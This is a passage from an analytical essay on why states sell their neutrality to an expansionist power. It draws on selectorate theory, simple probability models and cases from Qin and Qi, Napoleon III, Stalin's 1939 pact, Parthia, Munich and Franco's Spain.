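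These divisions affected France's choice of allies. Its natural partner against Germany was the Soviet Union, as Russia had been in 1914. The French right had long favoured a hard line towards Germany, but many conservatives now feared that an alliance with Moscow would strengthen the French Communists and that a war would end in revolution. France signed a pact with the Soviet Union in 1935, but the two governments never added a military agreement.

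On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which Germany had promised to keep demilitarised. On the same day he offered France and Belgium 25-year non-aggression pacts. France had a caretaker government and an election seven weeks away. The generals said they could do nothing serious without mobilising, and ministers did not want to call up voters just before the vote. France protested to the League of Nations and did nothing more. The Popular Front won the election, a wave of strikes followed, and some on the right took up the slogan "Better Hitler than Blum", after the new Socialist prime minister, Léon Blum. For a factory owner who believed that revolution was close, the slogan reflected a judgement that he would lose more to the left than to Hitler, and it had little to do with underestimating Germany's strength.

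Domestic division was only one reason for French weakness. The army also greatly overestimated the German force in the Rhineland, and the government was unwilling to act without Britain, which did not want to fight. In September 1936 Blum's government, which the right feared, began a large rearmament programme.

The case also shows how easily such a theory can fit any outcome. A historian who already knows that a country failed to resist can almost always find a quarrel among its leaders, a social conflict or a shaky government. A better test would rate countries on the four features before looking at what they did, and would include countries that resisted. Britain in July 1914 would have rated poorly. Its Cabinet was split over the war, its government needed Irish votes for a majority in Parliament, and Ulster was close to civil war. Yet Grey turned down Germany's offer, and Britain was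 at war within a week. Schweller has good grounds for concluding that fragmented states are more prone to underbalance, but a buyer cannot predict from fragmentation alone which targets will give way.

### Why a leader with few supporters may cost less

A buyer also needs to know how much it must pay a target's government. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith modelled a similar purchase, in which a donor gives foreign aid in return for a change in the recipient's policy. They build on a theory of how leaders stay in power. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, bases this theory on the sizes of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in office, which may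 be close to half the voters in a democracy or a few dozen officers in a dictatorship.

A concession to a foreign power can hurt a leader's supporters along with everyone else, so the leader has to compensate those supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *A Political Economy of Aid*, argue that this is easier with a small coalition, because the leader can hand out private rewards. A leader with a large coalition relies more on public goods, such as roads or schools, and finds it harder to compensate supporters. Both leaders gain from the deal, and the donor's citizens gain or at least do not lose, but the recipient's citizens are worse off.

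A simplified example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose a target has a million people, and selling its neutrality leaves each of them worse off by 10 because it makes a later attack more likely. The leader can give each supporter a gift worth 10, or spend 100,000 on a public work that the treasury could not otherwise afford and that is worth 10 to every inhabitant.

| Supporters the leader needs | Cheapest way to make up their loss | Cost |
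| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Gifts | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | Gifts | 10,000 |
| 500,000 | Public work | 100,000 |

The leader keeps anything the buyer pays above these sums. With 100 supporters, a payment of just over 1,000 is enough to buy a decision that costs the population 10 million. The other 999,900 people get nothing, but the leader does not need their support. A large selectorate can lower the price further, because a supporter who deserts the leader then has many competitors for a place in the next winning coalition. The supporter may therefore stay loyal even if the gift does not cover the whole loss.

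*Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2007) tested an earlier version of the model on American aid since the Second World War. Leaders with small coalitions were more likely to receive aid, but among recipients, those with larger coalitions received more. We would expect this if leaders with larger coalitions require more aid in return for a concession and donors avoid those who require the most. The tests in the 2009 paper, which cover aid from rich countries between 1960 and 2001, also support the model. The data are better evidence of who receives aid than of what donors get for it, since governments do not announce every concession.

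A donor that wants a military base or a vote at the United Nations usually leaves the recipient's government in place, so the leader's supporters keep their privileges. A conqueror may take those privileges away, and the people closest to a narrow government have the most to lose. Suppose that each of the 100 supporters has privileges worth 5,000, and that selling neutrality adds a 50% chance of losing them. The compensation each needs rises from 10 to 2,510, and the total rises from 1,000 to 251,000, more than twice the price of the government with 500,000 supporters. A narrow government is therefore cheap only if the buyer can persuade its members that they will keep their places, or can find a few influential members who could prosper elsewhere.

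### How Qin took the other states

Qin, a state in western China, bought officials like these on a large scale in the fourth and third centuries BC. It faced six other major states, and Qi, on the coast, was the farthest east. *The Warring States Period (453-221)* (Eno 2010) describes how rulers had begun to recruit talented men from other states, and how Qi in particular rewarded them with high office. A minister who had already changed employers once could hope to do it again if his state fell.

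Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, asks why one state conquered all the others in ancient China but none did so in early modern Europe. Qin started 51 of the 95 wars involving great powers between 356 and 221 BC. Its victims' neighbours combined to resist it only eight times, though many theorists expect states to combine against any power that threatens to dominate them. Qin defeated or broke up five of the eight alliances, and the other three beat it without stopping its rise. The other six states also fought each other in 27 of the 95 wars.

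Bribery helped Qin most when it turned a court against its own general. In about 260 BC, Qin had failed to beat Zhao's army after two years, so it bribed high officials in Zhao to have the capable commander dismissed, and then won a crushing victory. In 247 BC an alliance under a general from Wei drove Qin's forces back to the Yellow River. Qin paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. The king feared a domestic rival more than he feared Qin, which eventually destroyed his state. Hui thinks Qin's conquest became more or less inevitable only after this.

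Europe also had subversion and assassinations, and its would-be conquerors also tried to divide their enemies. Hui therefore puts more weight on how states raised money and soldiers. Qin conscripted and taxed its people through a central administration that reached individual households. France and the Habsburgs, the first powers to seek dominance in Europe, relied on mercenaries, loans and the sale of offices, and often could not pay for their armies or hold what they conquered. Qin also broke agreements more blatantly than European states did and killed defeated soldiers en masse so that its enemies could not recover. On this account, bribes made Qin's wars cheaper, but a state without Qin's administration and army could have spent as much gold and still failed.

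### Qi keeps its grain

In 260 BC, four years after King Jian came to the throne of Qi, the armies of Qin and Zhao were facing each other at Changping. Zhao was short of food and asked Qi for grain, but Qi refused. Chinese Text Project's *Qi 2*, a chapter of the *Zhan Guo Ce*, a collection of stories about the period's diplomats, includes an adviser's plea to the king. The adviser said that Zhao shielded Qi as lips shield teeth, and that if Zhao fell today, disaster would reach Qi and Chu tomorrow. He also thought that grain could decide the campaign, because Qin planned to withdraw if Zhao's friends stood by it and attack if they did not. Qi still sent no grain, and Qin starved and destroyed Zhao's army.

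The wording of the speech is doubtful. The *Zhan Guo Ce* attributes it to Su Qin, who by then had been dead for more than twenty years. The *Shiji*, the first general history of China, written by Sima Qian around 100 BC, attributes it to Zhouzi, who is otherwise obscure. Both works report that Qi refused the request for grain and that someone then warned the king, but only the *Shiji* adds that he ignored the warning.

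The *Shiji* also has the fullest account of what came next. The king's mother, who guided policy in his early years, was careful to stay on good terms with Qin. After she died in 249 BC, Hou Sheng became chief minister and accepted large amounts of gold from Qin. He sent many of his retainers there, and Qin paid them too. They came home and urged the king to visit Qin's court, neglect his defences and refuse to help the other states. Sima Qian also reports that in 237 BC a strategist advised Qin's king to bribe his rivals' powerful ministers, estimating that this would cost no more than 300,000 pieces of gold and would finish all the rival states.

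Qin then conquered Han, Zhao, Wei, Chu and Yan between 230 and 222 BC, while Qi stood aside. In 221 BC King Jian and Hou Sheng finally closed Qi's western border and posted troops there, but the Qin army came from the north, through Yan. The king took Hou Sheng's advice and surrendered without a fight.

King Jian did not share his minister's profit. In another chapter of the *Zhan Guo Ce*, an official urges him to fight, pointing out that Qi still has several hundred thousand soldiers and could use exiled nobles from the conquered states. The king instead believes an envoy from Qin who promises him 500 *li* of land (a *li* is about a third of a mile). Qin sends him to live among pines and cypresses, where he starves to death. He had a precedent to warn him, since in 312 BC, as Hui recounts, Qin had offered the king of Chu 600 *li* to break an alliance with Qi and then handed over six.

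### Gold, distance and old quarrels

The order of events is the best reason to doubt that gold explains Qi's neutrality. Qi refused the grain eleven years before Hou Sheng became chief minister. Qi also stayed out of the war in 257 BC, when Wei and Chu sent armies that saved Zhao's capital from Qin. Qin may have paid someone in Qi earlier, but Sima Qian attributes the policy of those years to the king's mother. Qin's gold paid for Qi to continue a policy it had already chosen.

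Old quarrels largely explain why Qi chose neutrality. In one story in the Chinese Text Project's chapter, Qi promises to help its ally Han against Qin, then leaves the fighting to Chu and Zhao and conquers Yan in thirty days. Yan took revenge in 284 BC, leading an alliance that included Qin and Zhao. The allies overran nearly all of Qi, which took five years to recover its territory and never regained its former strength. Hui dates Qi's isolationism from this defeat. When Zhao asked for grain in 260 BC, many people in Qi would have remembered Zhao's soldiers as invaders.

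Later events gave Qi little reason to change its mind. In 241 BC Zhao led the last joint attack on Qin. When it failed, the allied army attacked Qi and took one of its towns. Zhao may have been punishing Qi for sending no troops to the alliance. Even so, a minister who took no money from Qin could still have argued that Qi's possible partners were dangerous.

Distance made neutrality comfortable, since Qin had to deal with Han, Wei and Zhao before it could easily reach Qi. Sima Qian gives Qi's position on the eastern sea as one reason it had peace for more than forty years. But distance protected Qi only while those three states survived. Qin had conquered them all by 225 BC, so neither distance nor a grudge against Zhao can explain why Qi was still unprepared. The bribes explain this better, because Hou Sheng and his retainers reportedly argued against preparing for war.

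By then, though, Qi probably could not have stopped Qin. Hui judges that from 257 BC even the six states together were no match for Qin, although she warns against relying too heavily on such calculations, given the alliance's victory in 247 BC. Qi's help would have mattered most in 260 BC, before Hou Sheng took office, or in 247 BC, when he had been chief minister for only two years. If Qin's gold changed the outcome through him, it most likely did so by keeping Qi out of the war of 247 BC, but no surviving source records that Qi was otherwise about to join.

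Sima Qian may also have overstated the importance of the bribes. He was writing more than a century later, and he quotes a song in which the people of Qi blamed the king's choice of retainers for his fate. A defeated people may prefer to blame traitors for a policy that had given them forty years of peace. *Jian of Qi*, an encyclopedia article, says only that some sources allege that Hou Sheng was in Qin's pay. Hou Sheng also helped close the border in 221 BC, which a loyal agent of Qin would be unlikely to do. He may have taken the gold for advice he would have given anyway, then changed his mind once Qi was the only other state left.

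## Hope: believing the buyer will stop, or be stopped

A ruler may see the danger, care about the future and stand to lose everything, and still sell his neutrality because he expects something to prevent the attack. He doubts the first premise of the case for refusing, which is that the buyer will be able and willing to attack him once the rival is gone.

The ruler may hope that the buyer has limited aims and will stop on its own, as the duke of Yu did when he relied on kinship. He may hope that the buyer and the rival will exhaust each other. Or he may hope that someone else will stop the buyer, as Duan Gui did when he advised the house of Han to give up land and wait for another house to refuse.

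### How strong each hope has to be

In the acceptance rule for short horizons, hope lowers q, the amount that selling adds to the chance of conquest. This example, which ignores delay, shows how much hope a target needs before it will sell. The target would lose 100 if the buyer conquered it, and it gains 20 by selling, counting both the payment and the fighting it avoids. If it refuses, it still runs a 30% risk of conquest, because resistance may fail.

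Suppose a target that sells will survive only if the buyer has limited aims, and the target puts the probability of this at h. Selling raises its risk of conquest from 0.3 to 1 − h. If the gain from selling is 20 and the loss from conquest is 100, selling is worthwhile when 20 ≥ (1 − h − 0.3) × 100, so h must be at least 50%. More generally, h must be at least 1 − r − G/L, where r is the risk of conquest after refusing, G is the gain from selling and L is the loss from conquest. A target with poor prospects of resisting therefore needs less hope. With the same gain and loss, an h of 20% is enough if r is 60%.

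A target that hopes the war will exhaust the buyer may also gain from it, since a state with a fresh army can demand land from two tired neighbours or dictate the peace between them. If that prize is worth 20, the required probability falls from 50% to about 42%. But the war must be long, and it must leave the buyer too weak to attack. A target that sees a 65% chance of a long war, and a 65% chance that such a war would weaken the buyer enough, only just reaches 42%.

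Rescue must again be at least 50% likely. If three states decide independently whether to step in, each needs only a 21% chance of stopping the buyer. But they may all be waiting for each other, and if they always make the same choice, the chance of rescue is only 21%.

A target may also combine weak hopes. It might see a 25% chance each that the buyer's aims are limited, that the buyer will exhaust itself, and that others will come to the target's rescue. If these are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is 58%, so the target can reasonably sell its neutrality even though it thinks each one is unlikely.

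### Telling a gamble from wishful thinking

A better test of whether a ruler was deceiving himself than the outcome is whether he changed his estimate when evidence arrived, since a reasonable gamble can end badly. Suppose a target is 70% confident that the buyer has limited aims, and the buyer then breaks a promise. If a buyer with limited aims would do that one time in five, and a buyer without them four times in five, the target's confidence should fall to 37%. In the example above, that is no longer enough to justify selling.

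Arming, seeking allies or demanding more for its neutrality is the best evidence that a state has changed its estimate of whether the buyer will stop or be stopped. But inaction doesn't prove that the estimate is unchanged. A state may have learned the truth too late to have a better option, as Prussia did after Austerlitz. A government may also ignore a warning because it cares little about distant losses, which makes time horizons hard to measure in Edelstein's theory.

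### Prussia's reassurances in 1864

A buyer can encourage other states to hope that its aims are limited, even if it gives them nothing. In 1864 Prussia invaded Schleswig and Holstein, two duchies under the Danish king. The other great powers had opposed a similar Prussian advance in 1848, but this time Britain, France and Russia stood aside, and Austria, Prussia's main competitor in Germany, sent troops to help.

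Goddard (2008) argues in *When Right Makes Might* that Prussia undermined a possible coalition by the way it justified its expansion. Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's minister-president, said publicly that he was upholding the Treaty of London of 1852, which protected the Danish monarchy. He privately told the French that he was acting for the rights of Germans.

Goddard identifies three effects of such justifications. First, they signal constraint, because other governments conclude that the rising power has tied itself to existing rules. Austria's foreign minister hoped to bind Prussia by getting its commitments in writing. Second, they set rhetorical traps that leave opponents without grounds to object. The British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, had based his case for defending Denmark on the treaty that Bismarck now claimed to be enforcing. Napoleon III, the French emperor, had championed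 national self-determination and would have looked inconsistent if he had forced Germans to live under Danish rule. Third, they affect what Goddard calls ontological security, a state's sense that its identity is safe. Russia and Austria saw themselves as defenders of the old dynastic order, and Bismarck spoke to them as a fellow conservative.

It is doubtful how far anyone believed Bismarck. One Austrian diplomat wrote in 1864 that restraining him was beyond human powers. The contrast with 1848 also has other explanations, because Russia had lost the Crimean War in the meantime and Austria was now on Prussia's side. Bismarck's language may have done little more than give British ministers who did not want to fight a respectable reason to stay out. Goddard's account is more persuasive for Austria, which helped a competitor expand and needed some reason to think the expansion would stop. In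 1866 Prussia used a quarrel over the duchies as its pretext for attacking Austria.

### Napoleon III expects a long war

Prussia needed France to stay neutral in that war. In October 1865 Bismarck visited Napoleon at Biarritz. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Napoleon III Watches*, he assured the emperor that Prussia had made no anti-French alliance with Austria and had not guaranteed Austria's possession of Venetia, which Napoleon wanted for Italy. Bismarck suggested that a larger Prussia would not threaten France, and Napoleon did not object. Neither seems to have asked for or given a definite commitment.

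Napoleon was therefore selling his neutrality for very little, and he expected his reward to come from the war itself. Military experts thought Austria was the stronger side and expected a long war, which would have let France set its own terms with both sides. *The Franco-Prussian War* (Wawro 2004) describes Napoleon boasting in a speech at Auxerre that he would use the war to enlarge France. In June 1866 he also signed a secret treaty with Austria, which promised to give up Venetia in return for French neutrality. He now had written terms from Austria, which most people expected to win, but only hints from Prussia.

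*Perceptions and alliances in Europe, 1865–1940* (Christensen, 1997) helps explain this kind of mistake by looking at how leaders perceive both the distribution of power among states and whether weapons and training favour attack or defence. A leader who thinks that the buyer's rival is strong and that defence has the advantage will expect a long war, and can leave the rival to fight it. But Austria was weaker than Napoleon III thought, and Prussia could attack much faster than he expected.

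The Prussian army defeated the Austrians at Königgrätz, which the French called Sadowa, on 3 July 1866, after three weeks of fighting. Austria lost 44,000 men there and soon gave up its role in Germany. Prussia annexed most of the northern German states and put the rest into a confederation that it controlled.

Napoleon's forecast was reasonable when he made it, because most experts shared it, but he was wrong not to prepare for any other outcome. Wawro reports that Napoleon expected the fighting to last into 1867 and had bought no supplies for a campaign in 1866. He had 63,000 soldiers in Algeria, 28,000 in Mexico and 8,000 in Rome. In France, barely 100,000 were ready for war, against a Prussian army three times as large.

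### Demands without an army behind them

Napoleon's minister of state, Eugène Rouher, urged him to attack Prussia and take the Rhineland. Napoleon tried to bluff instead. A month after the battle, while the Prussian army was still busy in Austria, he demanded German territory west of the Rhine. Bismarck refused, and Napoleon did not press the demand. He did obtain nominal independence for the southern German states, but Bismarck then signed secret defence treaties with them.

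Napoleon next tried to get Luxembourg, which belonged to the Dutch king. Bismarck kept France patient in 1866 by vaguely agreeing to help, while he was still organising the new confederation and negotiating with the south. By the time France pressed him in March 1867, he no longer needed that patience. He refused and encouraged German politicians and journalists to denounce the French claim. The southern states, which had most reason to fear Prussia, moved closer to it.

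Napoleon did change his estimate after Sadowa. He began to reform the army and warned in 1868 that France would fight if Prussia absorbed the south. But he found a new reason to hope. Wawro quotes him telling impatient generals in 1869 that Prussia would soon have neither money nor soldiers and that "everything comes to those who wait". Prussia did have trouble with taxes and with its southern neighbours. But by then its confederation had 30 million people to France's 38 million, and its army was a third larger than France's. Napoleon was once more counting on events outside his control to weaken an opponent that was growing stronger.

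Napoleon III's demands for compensation also cost him possible allies. Wawro argues that Bismarck quietly encouraged the French appetite for territory to make France look more threatening than Prussia. War on the Rocks' *Thinking in (Napoleonic) Times* describes how French warnings about Prussia backfired. Austria-Hungary feared that France would drag it into a war, and statesmen in Italy, Britain and Russia wondered whether France was the greater danger. In July 1870, days after France declared war on Prussia, Bismarck had *The Times* of London publish a draft treaty from 1866, in the French ambassador's handwriting, under which Prussia would have helped France take Belgium. Stephen Van Evera's MIT lecture notes attribute the neutrality of Russia, Britain and Austria mainly to Bismarck's deceptions and French belligerence. France fought alone, and the Prussians captured Napoleon at Sedan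 within seven weeks. France later gave up Alsace and part of Lorraine.

France is an imperfect example of a state that feared being attacked next. In Wawro's account, both leaders wanted the war of 1870, Bismarck to bring in the southern German states and Napoleon to rescue his unpopular regime. A more cautious emperor might have avoided it. But Napoleon's neutrality in 1866 had allowed Prussia to become strong enough to beat France without help from another great power.

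### What Stalin hoped for in 1939

In August 1939 Germany wanted to attack Poland without also fighting the Soviet Union. Britain and France had promised to defend Poland and were negotiating with Moscow. On 23 August the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany instead. A secret protocol assigned the Soviets a sphere of influence that included eastern Poland, Finland, Estonia and Latvia. The Red Army entered Poland on 17 September, so Stalin was Hitler's partner against Poland and neutral only in Hitler's war with Britain and France.

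The best-known statement of Stalin's motives is a speech he supposedly made to the Soviet leadership on 19 August. In *Stalin's speech, which was not*, Sluch (2018) traces the circulation of the text back to late autumn 1939 and disputes that Stalin ever gave the speech. *The Diary of Georgi Dimitrov, 1933–1949* is better evidence. Dimitrov, the Bulgarian head of the Comintern, Moscow's organisation of foreign communist parties, recorded a meeting with Stalin on 7 September 1939. Stalin told him he saw nothing wrong in the two groups of capitalist countries having "a good hard fight" and weakening each other. He said that the pact was helping Germany to some degree, and that "Next time, we'll urge on the other side."

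This is the hope of exhaustion, but Stalin also thought he could prolong the war by changing which side he helped. He was speaking two weeks after the pact, to a man who had to justify it to communists abroad, so he may have made the policy sound more deliberate than it was. According to a secondhand report from Paris in the Gisborne Herald (1939), a New Zealand newspaper, Stalin had warned a Bulgarian delegation that Germany was bound to lose. He seemed to expect Britain to win eventually, and to want to stop it from winning easily.

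Stalin needed little hope for the pact to look reasonable. According to Dimitrov's diary, Molotov, the foreign minister, told party leaders in May that Britain had first asked the Soviet Union to guarantee Poland and Romania while promising it nothing in return. Stalin later complained that the British and French had wanted to use the Soviets as unpaid farmhands. Poland would not let Soviet troops in, and the Red Army was fighting Japan on the Mongolian border. Britain had also put off resisting Germany for years, so refusing Hitler might have left the Soviet Union facing Germany with unreliable partners. If that risk was as high as the 60% in the example, a 20% chance of a long war in the West that weakened Germany would have been enough to make the pact reasonable. Memories of 1914 to 1918 made a much higher estimate plausible.

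### The fall of France

Germany attacked in the West on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice six weeks later. Hitler now controlled the French economy and could move most of his army east.

Stalin recognised that the danger had grown. At a lunch on 7 November 1940, Dimitrov heard him tell the Soviet leaders that they were not prepared for the kind of air war Germany and Britain were fighting. Soviet aircraft could stay up for only 35 minutes. He said that enemies, including states that pretended to be friends, would "devour us" if Soviet forces did not match theirs. The Red Army had already shown its weakness in the war against Finland, in which the defence commissar reported 233,000 casualties. It grew from about two million men in 1939 to about five million by June 1941.

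But Stalin was also still bargaining. On 25 November 1940 he told Dimitrov that he was offering Bulgaria a mutual-assistance pact and that, if Bulgaria accepted, the Soviet Union would join the alliance of Germany, Italy and Japan. Bulgaria declined. On 18 December Hitler ordered his army to prepare to invade the Soviet Union.

The land that Stalin had gained was supposed to be a buffer. The border moved more than 200 kilometres west in places, but the army neglected its old fortifications before the new ones were ready. Germany invaded in June 1941, and its troops reached Minsk, just east of the old border, in six days.

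### Buying time or ignoring the danger

Some historians think Stalin knew the attack would come and was buying time to prepare. Others think he refused to believe in it. Both views can find support in Dimitrov's diary.

The idea that Stalin was buying time fits the rearmament and the warning of November 1940. On 5 May 1941 he told graduates of the military academy that France had fallen because victory had made it complacent, and that the German army was not invincible. At the reception he called the Soviet policy of peace "a policy of preparation for war". However, Rossi (1949), in *The Russo-German Alliance*, found no documents showing that Hitler and Stalin signed the pact intending to break it at the first opportunity. Rossi wrote before the Soviet archives opened, but Stalin's remark about helping the other side next time is consistent with this finding. Stalin saw the pact as temporary,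 though that does not mean he expected Germany to attack.

Stalin's behavior in the last weeks is harder to explain as buying time. On 17 June the head of state security passed on a report from an agent in the German air ministry that preparations for the attack were complete. Stalin answered with an obscenity and called the agent a spreader of disinformation. On 21 June Dimitrov noted a telegram from China in which Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese leader, said Germany would attack that day, which was one day too early. Dimitrov telephoned Molotov, who told him, "There is a major game under way." Stalin let his commanders send an alert only late that night, with an order not to respond to provocations. Many units had not received it when the Germans attacked at dawn.

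Stalin had reasons to distrust the warnings. The dates given in earlier warnings had passed without an attack, Germany was spreading false explanations for its troop movements, and Britain stood to gain from drawing the Soviet Union into the war. He also thought Hitler would not open a second front while Britain was undefeated, and would make demands before attacking. On the morning of 22 June he complained to Dimitrov that the Germans had attacked "without declaring any grievances, without demanding any negotiations". He may have wanted to present himself as the victim of treachery, but the remark is also consistent with his having expected an ultimatum.

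So Stalin passes the test for 1940 but fails it for June 1941. After the fall of France he changed his view of how dangerous Germany was and acted on it, but he did not change his view of when and how it would attack, even with some three million German soldiers on the border. If he had only been buying time, he would still have put his troops on alert, unless he believed the alert itself would start the war. He probably did believe that, but only because he still thought Hitler could choose not to attack.

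Even if Stalin was trying to delay a German attack throughout, the pact helped him only if the Soviet Union could use the time better than Germany could. That required Germany to spend the time fighting in France. He had agreed to stay neutral based on a forecast of how well the French army would do, and he had no control over the result.

### Betting on someone else's war

Napoleon III likewise counted on the Austrian army to stop Prussia. In Polborn and Polborn's model, the middle player can safely wait while the others fight because the winner comes out no stronger. But Prussia gained seven million subjects in 1866, and Germany gained most of western Europe in 1940.

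A short war also leaves a target little time to learn. In a long war, it can watch the rival weaken and step in before the end. Napoleon had three weeks and Stalin had six, too little time for either to prepare an army and send it to the rival's aid.

A target that bets on a long war therefore has to prepare for a short one too, and the cost of preparing reduces its gain from selling. If the buyer has a 20% chance of a quick victory that would cost the target 100, an army that halves the loss is worth up to 10, which is half of what the target in the earlier example gained from selling.

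We can't tell from these two cases how often such a bet fails, because both are famous for its failure. Forecasts of other people's wars can also be wrong in the opposite direction. In 1914 many leaders expected a short war, but it lasted more than four years.

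## When selling neutrality is the better choice, and how often coalitions form

Napoleon III and Stalin both relied on another country's army to stop the buyer. Other governments have had better reasons to expect to survive the defeat of the buyer's rival. A government may be able to beat the buyer alone, or the buyer may still need its goodwill after winning. Delay may strengthen the government more than the buyer. Some buyers do not want its land.

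### A target strong enough to fight alone

In 69 BC the Roman general Lucullus was winning a war against Mithridates, king of Pontus on the Black Sea, and his son-in-law Tigranes, king of Armenia. Both kings wanted help from Parthia, the empire that ruled Iran and much of Mesopotamia. The Roman historian Sallust includes a letter in his *Histories* in which Mithridates warns the Parthian king that Rome will attack him next.

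Mithridates's best evidence is that Rome bought the neutrality of Antiochus, a king in Syria, and later turned on him. Antiochus was coming to help Macedon against Rome when the Romans diverted him by giving up Asia to him. After they had broken Macedon's power, they took his land as far as the Taurus mountains and 10,000 talents. Mithridates asks whether Parthia will be better able to resist once Pontus and Armenia have fallen. He urges the Parthian king to fight now, far from home, while Armenia is intact and Pontus still has soldiers who know how the Romans fight.

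Korolenkov (2023) argues in *Mithridates' Letter in Sallust's Historiae* that the letter does not reproduce a genuine document. Sallust was also writing after Rome had invaded Parthia, so he could easily give Mithridates an accurate forecast. But the two kings did ask the Parthian king, Phraates III, for help, and he had to choose.

Phraates had a grievance against Tigranes, who had taken Nisibis and part of Mesopotamia from Parthia. According to Smith, in *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology*, Phraates gave both sides fair promises. In *Plutarch's Lives, Vol. II* (1914 translation), Lucullus's envoys discovered that Phraates was secretly asking for Mesopotamia in return for joining Tigranes. Lucullus then decided to march on Parthia before finishing off his two exhausted enemies, but his soldiers refused to go.

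Cassius Dio's *Roman History* records that Pompey, who replaced Lucullus in 66 BC, quickly made friends with Phraates on the same terms and persuaded him to invade Armenia. By then Parthia was no longer merely neutral. According to the encyclopedia article *Phraates III*, Phraates reconquered Gordyene, Adiabene and northern Mesopotamia from Tigranes in 65 BC, but lost part of this reward when Roman troops drove him out of Gordyene and returned it to Tigranes, who had submitted to Rome.

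Rome attacked twelve years after the deal with Pompey, when Crassus crossed the Euphrates in 54 BC. The next year he led about 40,000 men towards Carrhae. Parthia did not need Pontus or Armenia to defeat him. Its cavalry army, perhaps a quarter as large, destroyed his force and killed about half of it.

Phraates could not have known this in 66 BC, but he had some reason for confidence, because in 129 BC the Parthians had destroyed the army of another Antiochus who was trying to reconquer Iran. Crassus made the Parthians' task easier at Carrhae by marching across open country with too few horsemen. But a larger Roman invasion under Mark Antony also failed in 36 BC, so Carrhae was not just luck. Selling neutrality made a Roman attack more likely, but it raised the chance of conquest much less.

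### A buyer that still needs the target after winning

Russia sold its neutrality to Prussia in 1870 and had nearly 44 years of peace with Germany. The 1856 Treaty of Paris, signed after Russia lost the Crimean War, had barred it from keeping warships or naval arsenals on the Black Sea. Bismarck had let the Russians know from 1866 that Prussia would support them in ending those restrictions. When France and Prussia went to war, Russia stayed out and warned Austria-Hungary to do the same.

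At the end of October 1870, with the main French armies beaten or captured, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the clauses. Bismarck helped arrange a conference in London, and in March 1871 the powers released Russia from them.

By then Bismarck could have refused to keep his promise to Russia, as he had refused Napoleon III over Luxembourg. But the new Germany had taken Alsace and part of Lorraine, and France, still a great power, was likely to want them back. Germany therefore had a lasting reason to keep Russia from siding with France. This gave it reason to keep its word even after victory, and doing so required no sacrifice.

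In 1870 a government with a discount factor of 0.95 would have weighed a loss 44 years away at about a tenth of its full size. The long peace also gave Russia time to find a partner. Germany let its treaty with Russia lapse in 1890, and by 1894 Russia had a military alliance with France.

Russia helped create the state that defeated it in the First World War. But nobody in 1870 could have foreseen that war, and a victorious France might have supported Austria-Hungary or Polish independence, both of which worried Russia more at the time. The bargain was weaker in what Russia received, because it gained the right to build a fleet but had built very little of one when it next fought Turkey in 1877.

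### When waiting helps the target

A target may sell its neutrality to fight later on better terms. In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (2008), Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argue that Britain appeased Germany in the 1930s for this reason. British leaders, they say, recognised the German threat early, thought Germany was already stronger militarily, and wanted to put off a confrontation until rearmament had closed the gap.

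At Munich in September 1938, Britain let Germany take the Sudetenland, the fortified border region of Czechoslovakia. Britain did more than stand aside, since it also pressed the Czechs to give way. In return it got Hitler's promise of peaceful relations and about a year before war, which helped it strengthen its air defences. At the time of Munich, the Royal Air Force had about five squadrons of Hurricane fighters and was only just receiving Spitfires. In July 1940 it had more than 40 squadrons of Hurricanes and Spitfires, and a chain of radar stations to direct them.

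Winston Churchill later replied that the year had left Britain and France worse off against Germany than at Munich. Czechoslovakia had some 35 divisions behind its fortifications, and Germany got rid of them without fighting. In March 1939 Germany seized the rest of the Czech lands, along with their arms factories and the army's equipment. Three of the ten German armoured divisions that attacked in the West in May 1940 relied on Czech-built tanks.

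Churchill's argument is hard to answer because a rival's defeat deprives the target of an ally and, if the buyer can use what it captures, also strengthens the buyer. Suppose, as an invented example, that the target has a power of 4, the rival 2 and the buyer 8. If the target and the rival fight together now, they have 75% of the buyer's strength. If the target waits a year, it grows by half, to 6, while the buyer grows only to 9. But the buyer has also taken over the rival's 2, so the target now has 6 against 11, or 55%. The target would have had to more than double its strength to keep the ratio at 75%.

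These sums count all power equally, but because Britain was an island, fighters and radar did more to prevent its conquest than Czech infantry could have done. The delay may therefore have been worthwhile for Britain alone. France, which had a land border with Germany and followed Britain's lead, lost more than it gained. Ripsman and Levy could also be right about what British leaders intended, even if those leaders misjudged who would gain from waiting.

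### A buyer that does not want the target's land

Two years after Munich, Britain was itself buying neutrality. Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, owed his victory in the Spanish Civil War partly to Germany and Italy, and German troops had reached his border in June 1940. If he let them through to attack Gibraltar, Britain could lose control of the entrance to the Mediterranean. CNA recounts that Britain, working with the United States, offered Spain a generous package of economic help. Britain also secretly paid Spanish generals to argue against joining the war, and Spain stayed out of it.

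Crawford (2008), in *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41*, calls British policy a "necessary and proximate cause" of Spain staying out of the war. He argues that the case is hard to explain otherwise, because Franco shared the Axis powers' ideology and had a chance to gain Gibraltar and parts of Morocco.

Franco may have stayed neutral only because Hitler would not meet his demands. Retrospect Journal's *The Forgotten Stance* cites the historian Paul Preston, who holds that Franco wanted to join the war and dismisses as propaganda the story that he outwitted Hitler to keep Spain out. When the two met in October 1940, Franco asked for much of French North Africa, but Hitler was unwilling to antagonise the Vichy government by promising it. British help could still have mattered, because it increased what Hitler had to offer. Spain was short of food and depended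 on the Allies for oil, so Germany would have had to replace those supplies as well as hand over territory.

Spain had little reason to fear that Britain would attack it after defeating Germany. Britain had a standing plan to seize another naval base if Spain entered the war, according to Danny Reviews' *Spain and the Great Powers in the Twentieth Century*. That threat gave Spain a reason to stay neutral, but it would end with Germany's defeat. The threat to Yu, by contrast, grew when Guo fell. After 1945 the victors shunned Franco's government but did not invade, and he ruled until 1975.

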